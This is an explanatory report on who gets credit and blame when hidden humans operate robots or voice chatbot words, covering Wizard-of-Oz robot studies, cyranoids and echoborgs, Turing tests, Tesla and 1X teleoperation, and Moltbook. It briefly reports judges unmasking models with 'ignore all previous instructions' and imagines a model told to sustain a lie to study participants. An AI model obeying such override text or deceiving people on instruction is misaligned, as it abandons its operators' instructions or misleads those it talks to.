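When people knew that a hidden experimenter had supplied Robovie's every word, the robot lost more than half its credit, though it kept a little. The experimenter gained most of the available credit. The programmer also lost credit, presumably because the experimenter now seemed to be supplying the ideas. Ratings of Robovie's agency, such as its capacity to think, remember and plan, fell from 2.95 to 1.38, and this drop statistically accounted for the robot's loss of credit.

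In a further experiment with 240 adults, Gary separately varied whether a person controlled the robot's speech, movement or gaze. Speech mattered most, and was often the only one that made a difference. If this holds for other robots, people would give the telepresence robot at Dana's meeting little credit of its own, because the member does all the talking even when software drives the robot.

The students' blame would probably have moved from Robovie to the wizard in the same way, given how large the shift in credit was. But Kim and Hinds found that credit and blame do not always shift together. Gary's participants also knew about the hidden person before they saw the robot, and they were watching somebody else. A student who had spent 15 minutes with Robovie, lost $20 and called it a cheat would have had to revise an existing opinion, and people don't always do that fully.

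### The objection to tricking people

*Ethical Challenges in the Human-Robot Interaction Field* (2021) objects both to deceiving participants and to the effects of that deception. Someone who has chatted with a robot secretly controlled by a person may expect too much of robots and lose trust when an autonomous one disappoints. Even researchers who inform participants beforehand can mislead them with vague or humanlike descriptions of the robot. The field had no standard practice for handling these problems.

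One reply, which *Magic in Human-Robot Interaction (HRI)* (2025) takes from earlier work, is that an encounter with a robot resembles a magician's performance, and that sorting it strictly into true and false misses the point. This is not very convincing for Robovie, because the students, unlike the audience at a magic show, did not know that someone would trick them.

A better defense is that some questions cannot be studied openly. If Kahn's team had told the students at the start that a person controlled Robovie, the students would have been judging a person instead of a robot. The deception was also brief, the stakes were small, and the researchers disclosed it afterwards. Companies that demonstrate a robot with a hidden operator have no such duty to tell the audience afterwards.

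Debriefing does not address every concern, though. Gary discusses the roboticist Noel Sharkey's argument that robots which speak, respond to touch and recognize faces risk deceiving people, especially children and the elderly, into believing they have minds. That objection applies whether or not a hidden person controls the robot, because the illusion comes from the robot's design.

### When an AI can play the wizard

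No robot in 2012 could have kept up Robovie's side of the conversation, so a hidden operator supplied the missing ability. A skeptic could have said that the accountability scores were therefore about an imaginary machine. Kahn and colleagues were open about this, since they were asking about robots "5 or 15 years out", a period that includes the present.

For conversation, the objection is now much weaker. Hriscu and colleagues' participants could not tell a language model from a hidden pilot. Researchers already use language models as live partners in experiments, and *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) cites examples on conspiracy beliefs and political polarization. *SRWToolkit* (2025), a toolkit for Wizard-of-Oz studies with robotic avatars, cites a 2024 paper by Fang and colleagues on how language models behave as wizards. When a model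 takes that role, the machine itself does the listening, which removes the problem Riek found in most of the 54 experiments.

The objection still applies to anything else the wizard does that the robot could not do alone, such as steering through a crowd or noticing a ball on the floor. How much that includes depends on the robot. Many researchers use a wizard because it is cheaper than programming a robot for one study.

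Replacing the wizard with a model also gives the researchers somewhat less control. A wizard with a script insists on five items every time, whereas a language model might look at the student's card and concede. The researchers could instruct the model to hold to the false count, but control would then be mixed, because they would have chosen the lie and the model would choose the words. Their position would be much like that of the member who told his AI to be "brief and firm", except that they would have intended the harm. Students would be right to think that no person was choosing Robovie's replies, but the miscount would still not be the robot's own doing.

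Better AI also makes a hidden human operator harder to detect. A student in 2012 who knew something about robots could have reasoned that no machine talked that well, so a person must be listening. A participant today has no reason to think so, and may never find out unless the researchers say so at the end.

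## People who speak a chatbot's words

Robovie was a robot that spoke a person's words. The reverse, a person speaking words that a machine chose, is harder to spot because people tend to assume that whoever says a sentence also thought of it.

### Milgram's cyranoids

Stanley Milgram, the American psychologist known for his obedience experiments, began testing that assumption in 1977 with pairs of people. One, the shadower, wore a small earpiece and repeated aloud whatever the other, the source, said into a radio microphone in a different room. Milgram called the pair a "cyranoid", after the poet in *Cyrano de Bergerac* who gives a handsome but inarticulate nobleman the words to woo Roxane. Shadowing takes little practice. People can repeat speech in their native language within a few hundred milliseconds of hearing it and still have attention left for nodding and gesturing.

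Milgram died in 1984 without formally publishing this work. Corti (2015), in *Developing the cyranoid method of mediated interpersonal communication*, reconstructs it from Milgram's papers at Yale and a talk he recorded in 1984. In one pilot study, Milgram was the source for four shadowers aged 16 to 32. Twenty adults each talked with one of them about personal and political questions, and according to Milgram, none suspected that the words were his.

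In another pilot, panels of up to six teachers interviewed boys of 11 and 12 to judge their intelligence. Each boy answered for himself in some interviews and repeated Milgram's answers in others. Milgram then told the teachers that the interviews had a very unusual feature and asked them to name it. None came close, though one had noticed an earpiece and thought the boy might be hard of hearing.

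The teachers placed one sixth-grader, Jason, at ninth-grade level in social studies when he spoke for himself and at tenth-grade level when a professor of psychology supplied his answers. Milgram thought the gain was so small because some teachers asked about fractions and parts of speech, which gave the professor no chance to show what he knew. These teachers had decided what a boy could answer before they heard him, so they didn't ask questions that could have shown he knew more.

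Milgram reported only selected remarks from his participants, and the US National Science Foundation twice declined to fund the research. But when Corti and his supervisor Alex Gillespie repeated two of Milgram's pilot studies, people again failed to notice that the words were someone else's, even when a child was speaking an adult's words or an adult was speaking a child's.

### A chatbot in the earpiece

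Corti and Gillespie (2015), in *A truly human interface*, replaced the human source with a chatbot and called the result an "echoborg". They ran three experiments in London, each with a ten-minute conversation. In two of them, the participant spoke aloud while a researcher in the next room listened through a hidden microphone, typed the words into the chatbot and read its reply into the shadower's earpiece. Replies took about four to six seconds on average. Other participants, for comparison, read the chatbot's replies on a screen. The chatbot supplied every reply except a few stock answers, such as "My name is Kim".

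The researchers told participants something different in each experiment. In the first, they explained the whole setup. Each participant typed messages to two partners, a human and a chatbot called Cleverbot, and had to say which was human. In the echoborg version, two women sat opposite the participant and spoke the replies, and the participant knew that neither would say anything of her own. In the second experiment, the researchers said that the partner was either relaying a chatbot's words or imitating a chatbot, but the words always came from Cleverbot. In the third, they did not mention chatbots, and participants expected to chat with another volunteer.

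| What participants judged | Replies as text | Replies spoken by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: picked out the real human | 21 of 21 | 18 of 20 |
| Experiment 2: thought the partner was only imitating a chatbot | 11 of 30 | 22 of 28 |
| Experiment 3: said they felt they had talked to a computer or robot | 14 of 21 | 3 of 20 |

Having a person speak its words did not help the chatbot pass as human when participants knew about the arrangement and could compare the chatbot with a real person. It did raise the chatbot's human-likeness rating from 2.1 to 4.1 out of 10, but the human partner scored above 8 either way. In the other two experiments, where participants had less information, the interface changed their judgment.

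The people who met an echoborg without knowing it noticed that something was wrong. They rated it no more humanlike than the other group rated the text, and they felt less comfortable (3.4 out of 10, against 5.5). But they attributed the strangeness to the woman in front of them. Fifteen of the 20 suspected that she was acting or following a script. When asked what the experiment was for, four guessed that it concerned shy or introverted people, and three that it concerned people with a disability such as autism. *The Body That Speaks*, a later review of the method, adds that some participants thought the speaker had a personality disorder. Someone who secretly relays a bad chatbot's words may therefore lose other people's respect because of its mistakes.

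The same programs supplied the words in both conditions, so the difference in attribution must have come from how people received them. The echoborg added a face, a voice, gestures and physical presence all at once, so the experiments don't show which of these mattered. A phone call, with a voice but no body, falls somewhere between the two conditions. Each of the last two experiments used a single shadower and fewer than 31 people per group. Corti and Gillespie also acknowledge that people in a laboratory may be quick to suspect acting.

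### Who bothers to ask "What do you mean?"

Hearing a chatbot's words from a person also changed how people behaved during the conversation. Corti and Gillespie (*Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents*, 2016) had 108 people talk to Cleverbot, either through a shadower or on a screen. They told half of each group beforehand that a chatbot would choose the words. They then counted how often participants tried to clear up a misunderstanding, for instance by asking "What?" or repeating a puzzling phrase as a question.

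The odds that a participant would query a given reply were 32% lower when replies appeared on a screen than when a person spoke them, and 41% lower if the participant knew about the chatbot. One participant who used a screen and did not know about the chatbot asked about a strike on the London Underground, got an answer about a celestial being and divine intervention, and replied, "Fair enough."

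When Cleverbot asked for clarification, however, neither the screen nor the warning significantly affected whether people explained themselves. Corti and Gillespie suggest that answering such a request is close to a reflex, whereas making one implies that the other party has a mind that can go back over what it said. On average, Cleverbot cleared up only 22% of the misunderstandings that participants pointed out to it, while participants cleared up 84% of those it pointed out to them. The people most convinced that they were dealing with a human mind therefore made the most effort to clear up misunderstandings, and most of that effort failed.

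### With a current model in the earpiece

The three chatbots in these experiments, Cleverbot, Mitsuku and Rose, were weak by today's standards. They lost track of the conversation and answered questions with unrelated remarks, which made participants think of scripts and disorders. A person relaying a current model would give participants much less to explain. But the advantage of a body over a screen would probably shrink, because a modern model can also pass for a person in text. In the first experiment, participants rated the human partner's words about the same whether they came from a screen or a shadower.

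Most reports of people speaking a current chatbot's words come from job interviews. In 2024, Fortune's *Elon Musk's xAI cofounder calls out cheating interviewee* described applicants typing an interviewer's questions into a chatbot and reading the answers from the side of the screen. The interviewer said one candidate's use of the AI model Claude was "way too obvious". *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026) is a study of applicants who record their answers for an AI to assess. Some Reddit users said that applicants had language models write the answers and even had AI voices deliver them, leaving no human speaker.

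Estimates of how common this is come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Hirevue, which sells cheating detection, describes cheats as "only a small minority" of candidates in *Do Cheaters Prosper* (2025). Glider AI, another vendor, cites an analysis by Fabric that flagged 38.5% of candidates in 19,368 interviews between July 2025 and January 2026. The analysis found that 34% of the candidates it counted as caught had used a voice assistant on a second device, which comes close to an echoborg. Being flagged does not prove that a candidate cheated, and Hirevue points out that cheating is hard to define, since candidates have long rehearsed with coaches and kept notes.

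Vocabulary is a poor clue to whether a person or an AI is speaking, because people may sound like a chatbot after reading a lot of its prose. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), which covers more than 737,000 hours of talk, reports that *delve*, *meticulous* and other words ChatGPT favors abruptly became more common in unscripted podcast conversation after ChatGPT's release.

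*Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (2026) recommends a different test, in which employers let candidates use AI openly, then ask them to explain and modify what they produced and answer follow-up questions about their own decisions. Corti and Gillespie's participants asked this kind of question more often when they believed they were talking to a person. Such questions would have exposed Cleverbot within a minute, but a current model can handle many of them, so they have to concern things that only the candidate knows.

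Researchers have also had interviewers speak a current model's words. In *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a co-interviewer request one to three follow-up questions from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, during a live interview, then choose one and ask it, sometimes after editing it. Unlike an echoborg, the co-interviewer could reject a question, so the person and the model shared control. According to the summary in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), interviewers still worried about discriminatory phrasing, about missing an interviewee's nonverbal cues while attending to the AI, and about who would be accountable if a question did harm.

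### A witness and a wedding

Two recent court cases depended on words that someone else may have supplied. Legal Futures' *High Court* describes a claimant who testified through an interpreter in London in January 2026 and paused for a long time before answering. The opposing barrister and the interpreter heard interference coming from him, and he turned out to be wearing smart glasses. After he took them off, a voice began playing from the phone in his jacket. He later said he had thought the voice was ChatGPT.

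The judge did not believe the witness. She found that someone had been coaching him over a phone call, so the AI was only an excuse. She said she did not have to determine who the coach was. She rejected all of his evidence and, as Solicitors Journal's *UAB Business Enterprise v Oneta Limited* reports, ruled on March 11 that another man owned the disputed company. Her reasoning would also apply if an AI model had been feeding him the answers.

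A friend acting as registrar for the day used a ChatGPT speech to conduct a couple's wedding in Zwolle, the Netherlands, and pronounced them "not only husband and wife, but above all a team", according to Arab News' *Dutch couple's marriage annulled due to ChatGPT speech* (2026). The court annulled the marriage because the couple had never declared that they would fulfil the duties of marriage, as Dutch law requires, although they argued that they had meant to marry.

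The ruling describes the speech as ChatGPT's work. The couple deny this in NL Times' *Couple denies using ChatGPT for wedding ceremony after court annuls marriage* (2026). They say the friend wrote the speech himself and only asked ChatGPT whether it was legally valid. They blame the municipality, whose registrar was supervising and let the ceremony stand even after a guest raised doubts. Under either account, the marriage was void even though the couple had written none of the speech, because its validity depended on what they had declared and not on who had drafted the words.

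### Who answers for the words

The person who speaks a chatbot's words is the obvious one to hold responsible. A job applicant who reads out a chatbot's answer does so by choice, and the speaker is the last person who can stop the words before they cause harm. In Malle and colleagues' model, the speaker can therefore be blamed even for harm they did not intend.

However, fast shadowing leaves hardly any time for judgment. Corti cites evidence that people can repeat speech without fully processing its meaning. Milgram compared shadowing, in which a source tells the shadower what to say, with his obedience experiments, in which one person tells another what to do. That comparison may not do much to excuse the shadower, since Carro and Lagnado's participants heavily blamed a human who obeyed an AI.

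Openness makes more difference. The interpreter in the London courtroom also spoke another person's words all day, and nobody would hold her responsible for the claimant's lies, because everyone knew what her job was. Some evidence suggests that listeners can separate a speaker from the words they repeat. One of Milgram's students, Andrea Martin, showed people a video of someone giving liberal or conservative answers, and told some of them that the speaker was only repeating a source. The results did not support her expectation that viewers would attribute the opinions to the speaker anyway. This was one unpublished master's thesis, though, and disclosure only works if people believe it. When Milgram told one listener that her partner was only repeating someone else's words, she refused to accept it, and the shadower had to show her the radio.

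Whoever sets up a hidden relay knowingly keeps the listener from learning that the words come from a chatbot. That is a strong reason to hold them responsible for the deception, but a weaker reason to hold them responsible for each sentence. Corti and Gillespie could not have predicted Cleverbot's replies, which drew on its past conversations with strangers on the internet. They debriefed everyone in the third experiment, and no participant objected to the deception or to a friend or relative going through the same thing. In a job interview, the applicant usually both sets up the relay and does the talking, so they cannot shift responsibility to another person in either role.

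The model's maker has the strongest argument against being held responsible, because it does not know the occasion on which the words will be used. A speech that voids a marriage when used at a wedding would be harmless at an anniversary party. The argument is weaker when the words would be wrong on any occasion, such as a discriminatory interview question or a false assurance that a text meets the legal requirements. Only the maker can also correct such a fault for every user at once. California's bar on blaming an autonomous AI does not specify how to divide liability between maker and user.

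An interviewee offended by one of GPT-4o's questions will usually be aware only of the person who asked it. That is a practical reason to hold speakers responsible for what they say, and doing so gives them a reason to read a suggestion before voicing it. But a co-interviewer who had a few seconds to choose from three suggestions may take all the blame for a sentence that a company's model wrote.

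## One humanoid robot that a person or an AI can drive

Robovie always spoke for a person, and Corti and Gillespie's echoborgs spoke for a chatbot. Ghost-in-the-Loop, a newer humanoid robot system described in *Can People Distinguish Human and AI Agency in Humanoid Teleoperation?* (Li, Dendo and colleagues, 2026), can do either. The robot's face, voice and body stay the same whether a person or an AI controls it.

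They built it so that one person could serve more people. Someone who drives a robot has to attend to it the whole time, so they can't easily look after several robots or customers. An AI that took over for part of a conversation would free the driver to help someone else. Whoever was talking to the robot might then be talking to a person in one sentence and an AI in the next.

### How a person or an AI fills the same body

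The robot is a G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree, with a camera and a screen that shows its face. Whoever is in control acts through the robot's voice, the face on the screen, and its upper-body movements.

When a person drives, a streaming service carries the pilot's speech to the robot. Software tracks the pilot's facial expression and converts it into values, such as how far the jaw is open, that animate the face on the screen. Equipment built around a virtual reality headset turns the pilot's upper-body movements into the robot's.

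When the AI drives the robot, an OpenAI model processes the participant's speech and generates a reply, which ElevenLabs software speaks in a cloned voice. An NVIDIA program generates facial movements from the audio, and a model the team calls voice2hand generates hand gestures from the speech. The AI's facial and hand movements are therefore derived from its voice, whereas a person produces all three together. These gestures can fit the rhythm of a sentence, but the model would probably be poor at pointing to the object the sentence is about.

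Because the channels are separate, a designer could in principle leave the talking to a person and the gestures to an AI. Li and colleagues compared only a person-driven robot with an AI-driven one, and they mention blended control as future work.

### Fifty people judge eight clips

The researchers recorded eight clips of the robot working on a task or chatting, each about 5 to 40 seconds long. Fifty people recruited online watched the clips one at a time and rated who was in control on a scale from -10 (AI) to 10 (human).

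The average ratings for the two kinds of clip differed by only 0.34 points (90% confidence interval -0.98 to 1.67). A small difference does not by itself show that people can't tell a person from an AI, because a study with few participants can easily miss a real difference. Li and colleagues therefore ran an equivalence test, in which the researcher chooses the smallest difference that would matter, assumes the true difference is at least that large, and looks for evidence against this assumption. In an ordinary test, the researcher instead assumes there is no difference and looks for evidence of one.

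Li and colleagues chose a margin of 2 points in either direction. They tested separately whether the data ruled out a true difference of -2 or lower and a true difference of 2 or higher. The data ruled out both, and the larger p-value was .021. Checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between -2 and 2 is a quicker way to reach the same conclusion.

The verdict depends on the bounds of 2 points, which the paper does not justify. The same data would have failed the test with bounds of 1.5 points, because the interval extends to 1.67. The paper also gives the difference between the two conditions but not the average for either one, so viewers may have been unsure about every clip, or they may have confidently called all of them AI. Clips that fooled people in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average.

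Participants explained their ratings by citing how natural the robot seemed, its pacing and response times, and whether its speech, face and gestures matched. They tended to answer "AI" when they noticed rigid timing, repeated movements or a mismatch between speech, face and gestures. These cues are reasonable, but a slow connection or a clumsy pilot could produce all of them. The equipment may also have made the pilot look artificial, since viewers saw the pilot's expressions only as an animation and the robot's joints limited which gestures it could reproduce.

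The viewers could only watch, so they couldn't interrupt the robot, ask it an odd question or hold out a hand to it. Li and colleagues call the study preliminary and limit their conclusion to brief, structured interactions.

### When people can test the machine

*React to This (RTT)* (Zhang, Etesam and Lim, 2025) proposed a Turing test without words and reported an experiment in which participants could interact with the character they were judging. In the test, a judge spends one minute with a character and then decides whether a person is operating it. An AI passes if most judges believe a person is.

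In the first trial, a hidden person drove all six cartoon characters, which appeared on a large television. The researchers told the 20 participants that the characters were autonomous and asked them to find out what each could do. People waved, pretended to poke the characters, threw punches and tried to peel a banana character. Afterwards, 8 of the 20 suspected that a person controlled at least one character, while 9 believed that all six were autonomous.

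Their reasons depended heavily on what the character looked like. Four people suspected that someone was driving the human character because it reacted most and answered quickly. Nobody suspected this of the banana or the toilet. One participant, however, thought that quick reactions made a character more likely to be autonomous. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that telling people the characters were autonomous may have influenced their answers.

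Timing also misled people in the experiment by Hriscu and colleagues, where a human pilot or a language model answered through a physical robot. The researchers had slowed the model by about 0.3 seconds per character to imitate a human typist. Participants cited slowness 70 times as a reason for answering "AI" and 20 times for answering "human". Made-up answers were a better clue. The model answered eight questions that its briefing document did not cover, and participants identified it correctly in six of those cases.

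The largest study, *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures* (Nakajima, 2026), surveyed 9,341 people in Brazil, China, France, India, South Korea and the United States. Each person watched 12 videos of real robots and answered questions, including whether a person was remotely controlling the robot. Without labels, people were right 52.4% of the time. They were right 64.7% of the time when a person was controlling the robot but only 44.6% of the time when nobody was, which suggests that they were inclined to suspect remote control. Hriscu and colleagues' participants, by contrast, usually answered "AI". The videos in Nakajima's study all came from Nakajima's institute, so that it was certain how each robot was controlled.

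### What text conversations add

Text conversations give judges fewer cues but more opportunity to ask questions. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had judges chat with a person and an AI at the same time and then decide which one was human. A judge guessing at random would pick the AI half the time.

| AI system | Length of chat | How often judges picked it as the human |
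|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with a persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-5 with a persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with a persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% |

The persona was an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. ELIZA's poor results show that the judges were trying and could spot a weak machine. The persona changed GPT-4.5's results, which suggests that judges were responding to style as well as ability. The Finnish test in *Cultural Competence in Context* supports this, because judges who relied on language, most often colloquial Finnish, were wrong more often than right. Judges who asked about memories, tastes and experiences did slightly better than chance.

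Jones and Bergen found that judges did best when they said something bizarre or typed commands such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few judges tried this, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. The 50 people who watched clips of the Ghost-in-the-Loop robot could not try it, though someone standing in front of the robot could.

People may fail these tests because they overlook differences between a person and an AI, or because the two behave alike. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, separated the two explanations. More than 3,800 people saw pairs of written answers to questions about short stories, one by a human and one by an AI, and had to pick out either the human's or the AI's. Scores were on a scale where zero means guessing. When people looked for the AI's answer, they scored 1.36 against GPT-4 and 0.77 against the newer GPT-5. When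 they looked for the human's answer, they scored 1.10 against GPT-4 and 0.27 against GPT-5.

People therefore still did better than chance, though only slightly in the hardest case. But a simple statistical model based on features such as length, typos and punctuation identified the source 98% of the time for GPT-4 and 92.5% of the time for GPT-5. GPT-5 scored about 2 as a judge, well above the human participants. People had missed most of the evidence that was still in the text. Li and colleagues' result leaves open which explanation applies to their robot. If people are overlooking differences, software that analyzes the robot's timing and gestures might succeed where the 50 viewers failed.

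### Tesla's robots at the bar

In laboratory studies, researchers eventually reveal who was in control. On October 10, 2024, Tesla's Optimus humanoid robots poured drinks, gave high fives and played rock, paper, scissors with guests at a company event in Burbank, California. The Los Angeles Times article *Tesla Optimus bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that employees elsewhere oversaw many of these interactions while AI handled the walking. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had asked for the robots only about three weeks earlier, which one of the sources said was too little time to get the software ready.

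On the webcast, Musk described a robot that could babysit, mow the lawn and walk the dog, but he did not mention the pilots. Guests who asked could find out. A video posted online appears to show a robot at the bar saying it was "assisted by a human", words that presumably came from the person driving it. Business Standard's *How Tesla's robots delivered drinks and smiles, but were 'not machines'* quotes a guest, Robert Scoble, who posted that a person was "remote assisting" and that an engineer had told him AI controlled the walking.

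Many guests did not feel misled, according to TechSpot, which quotes one who found it easy to tell that people were controlling some of the robots but thought the ones at the bar were "much more robotic". People who watched from home were less forgiving. Entrepreneur's *‘Not Yet Fully Autonomous’* reproduces a post by someone who had learned only from other people's videos that the robots had human pilots. The post accused Tesla of misleading the millions who saw the livestream. Guests had a better chance than viewers at home to learn the truth, which may explain much of the difference in their reactions.

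Investors were mostly impressed. Nancy Tengler, who runs an investment firm, wrote that Optimus had "looked remarkably human", an impression that human control would help explain. Gene Munster, another investor, said the robots had "fooled" him but still thought they showed the product's potential. Tesla's shares fell sharply the next day, but observers were also disappointed by how little Tesla had disclosed about its robotaxi, so we can't tell from the fall how investors felt about the robots' human operators.

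### A household robot with a remote "Expert"

1X Technologies began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot for household chores, in October 2025. DroneXL (2025) reported that every task needed a remote operator when the Wall Street Journal tested the robot. According to Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), a voice in the Journal's video told the reporter, "I am a remote operator in a different room in the building."

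1X says on its website that NEO "works autonomously by default" and that owners can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide it through chores it doesn't know. But its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told The Jerusalem Post that remote workers would do most of the work at first. A buyer who read just the website might expect the Expert to help only occasionally.

During a session, the 1X employee sees through NEO's cameras and hears through its microphones, as BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* explains. Owners decide when an operator may take over. They can also mark rooms as off limits and have the software blur people's figures. An owner can drive the robot too, using a phone app and a headset, so an AI, a 1X employee or a family member might be moving the same arm.

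Marques Brownlee, who reviews technology on YouTube, noted that 1X's launch video labeled the two scenes in which NEO acted by itself, opening a door and putting away dishes. Børnich replied that everything the video presented as AI was fully autonomous. Viewers might have expected labels on the scenes in which a person was driving, but they had to infer this from the lack of a label.

1X had told buyers about the operators, so the complaints were mostly about privacy. The Express Tribune's *£15k humanoid robot cleaner Neo sparks privacy fears with ‘expert mode’ feature* describes reactions ranging from excitement to "creepy". TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes a Reddit user who imagined police with a warrant ordering an operator to search the owner's wallet while the owner was out shopping. People who learn that a robot has a pilot then want to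 know who the pilot is and who can give the pilot orders.

The arrangement has lasted. In July, Mielnik's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026) reported that NEO should reach its first American homes in late 2026, with operators steering it at first. In October, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, still described a robot controlled by an operator wearing a headset.

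Suppose the member with the overdue drill buys a NEO, and while handing the drill to Dana at his front door, the robot drops it on her foot. He knows whether he scheduled an Expert for that afternoon, but Dana may not even know that Experts exist. If she assumes the robot was acting alone, she will probably blame it more than if she knew someone was driving it, as the readers in Furlough and colleagues' study did.

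### After people discover the pilot

An experiment could measure people's trust in a robot, reveal its pilot, and then measure their trust again. Nobody seems to have done this, so the loss of trust that *Ethical Challenges in the Human-Robot Interaction Field* predicts remains untested.

At a Tesla event in Miami in December 2025, an Optimus robot handing out water knocked some bottles off a table, raised both hands to its head and toppled backward. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough*, reports that people online took the gesture for a pilot removing a headset, and links their doubts to Tesla's earlier use of hidden operators. Nobody outside the company knows what happened. Tesla has trained its robots on the movements of workers wearing headsets, so the robot could conceivably have learned the gesture from them.

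Musk had said two months earlier that Optimus's kung fu was "AI, not tele-operated". The earlier event made this harder to believe, even if it was true. But this is one incident, and the people who comment on such videos may have been skeptical of Tesla anyway.

In Nakajima's experiment, half the participants saw text with each video that stated whether a person was driving and pointed out the visible signs. Their accuracy on this question rose by only 2.9 percentage points, to about 55%, even though the text had given them the answer. Many may not have read it or believed it. When they later watched videos without labels, they were still 2.8 points better at recognizing a pilot. The labels also made people a little less likely to overestimate what the robots could do, but only while the labels were shown.

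Nakajima concludes that makers should disclose any computer-generated footage or remote control in their demonstration videos, either in a permanent corner tag or in the first line of the caption or description. Few makers come close. On October 28, 2026, Token Runner checked ten videos from six robot makers. Three, all from the company Figure, were labeled autonomous. One had partial labels, five had none, and Token Runner could not check the last. Either kind of label would still rely on the maker's honesty, and viewers who guess right about half the time would rarely catch a false one.

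## Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that people were steering

Moltbook opened on January 28, 2026 as a forum much like Reddit, except that only AI agents were supposed to post, comment and vote, while humans watched. Observers had only text and the time it appeared, whereas people who watch a robot on video can at least study how its body moves. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that Peter Steinberger had released two months earlier. It keeps an AI agent running on its owner's computer, where the agent can use files and programs. An owner added an agent to Moltbook by telling it to sign up and then claiming it with a post on X.

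### Prophets, manifestos and an open database

On the first evening, an account called Dominus asked whether researching a subject and updating its own memory files meant it was experiencing something. The next day, another account opened the "Church of Molt", whose followers it called Crustafarians, and announced that 63 "Prophet seats" remained. Other accounts posted manifestos against humanity, promoted cryptocurrencies or wrote about secret languages. News reports around the world treated the posts as signs of emerging machine intelligence. One cryptocurrency rose 1,800% on the idea that the machines had become sentient.

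Three days after the launch, the security firm Wiz found that anyone could read Moltbook's database without logging in. It contained about 1.5 million API keys, the codes that programs use to identify themselves to a website. Anyone who copied an agent's key could post as that agent. The exposed data also showed that the claimed 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, an average of nearly 90 each. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that, as of February 2, only 20,894 of about 1.6 million registered agents had ever posted.

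People could post without a stolen key. *When Agents Talk* (2026), by 10a Labs, explains that Moltbook made agents solve a CAPTCHA, but a person could solve it by hand or with a language model and then post through a script. 10a Labs found two spam campaigns that used scripts, with a peak of about 5,000 posts in a minute.

Even the name on a post was therefore weak evidence of who wrote it. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) describes an account called SHAKEAI, which announced on February 4 that another agent, eudaemon_0, had joined its "Constitutional Core". Six minutes later, the eudaemon_0 account denied this and told readers to "check the author field before you trust the content". Moltbook had closed the breach only days earlier, and until then anyone who had copied eudaemon_0's key could have posted under its name.

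Press coverage soon shifted from machine intelligence to the people controlling the agents. The breach had shown only that a person could have written any given post. Meta, which owns Facebook, still bought Moltbook in March, according to Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*.

### Ning Li's timing method

The researcher Ning Li tried to tell people from agents by the timing of their posts. OpenClaw's documentation describes a "heartbeat" that wakes an agent at set intervals to work through a checklist, which may tell it to read Moltbook and consider posting. A person can also prompt an agent to post at any moment. Li therefore expected agents to post at regular intervals when left to themselves and at irregular intervals when people kept prompting them.

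Li measured evenness with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts, divided by the average gap. Dividing by the average makes it possible to compare an account that posts every hour with one that posts twice a day.

Suppose one account leaves gaps of 4.0, 4.2, 3.9, 4.1 and 3.8 hours. The average is 4.0 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.16 hours, so the coefficient is about 0.04. A second account leaves gaps of 0.2, 9, 1, 14 and 0.8 hours. Its average gap is similar, at 5.0 hours, but the standard deviation is about 6.2 hours and the coefficient is about 1.24.

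Li classed accounts with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and those in between as unclear. Of the 55,932 accounts in the fourteen-day dataset, only 9,838 had posted at least five times, the minimum for the calculation. Of these, 15.3% were classed as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear. The autonomous share varied widely when Li used shorter windows, from 9.2% before the site went offline to 47.9% after it came back.

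Li then searched for the first post in each of six viral episodes and checked the timing of the account behind it:

| Episode | Timing of the first account |
|---|---|
| Claims of consciousness | Irregular (above 1.0) |
| Crustafarianism | Very irregular (above 2.0) |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Very irregular (above 2.0) |
| Manifestos against humanity | Unclear (0.88) |
| Agents writing about "my human" | Too few posts to classify |
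| Secret languages | Too few posts to classify |

None of the six episodes began with a clearly autonomous account. Li concluded that people had probably staged the consciousness claims, the religion and the manifestos through AI accounts. Li attributes four of the six episodes to irregular accounts in the summary, but only three in the detailed results. Li attributed "my human" to the website itself, because Moltbook's instructions suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with.

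The search for origins used keywords, such as "awareness" and "existence" for the consciousness episode. The earliest post it found was about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Consciousness-related words later appeared in 9,955 posts and comments, but the method does not show that the first post led to the others. Thousands of agents running on a few similar models could have started writing about the subject independently. Even if a person wrote the first post, agents may have written many of the others without being told to.

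### Uneven gaps without a person, even gaps with one

Lewis accepts that very regular posting points to automation, since hardly anyone posts on the hour, day and night, for a week. Irregular posting is much weaker evidence that a person is posting, because an agent may reply when another account mentions it, retry after the website rejects a post, or stop because its owner has run out of paid usage. It may also wake on schedule, read the forum and post nothing.

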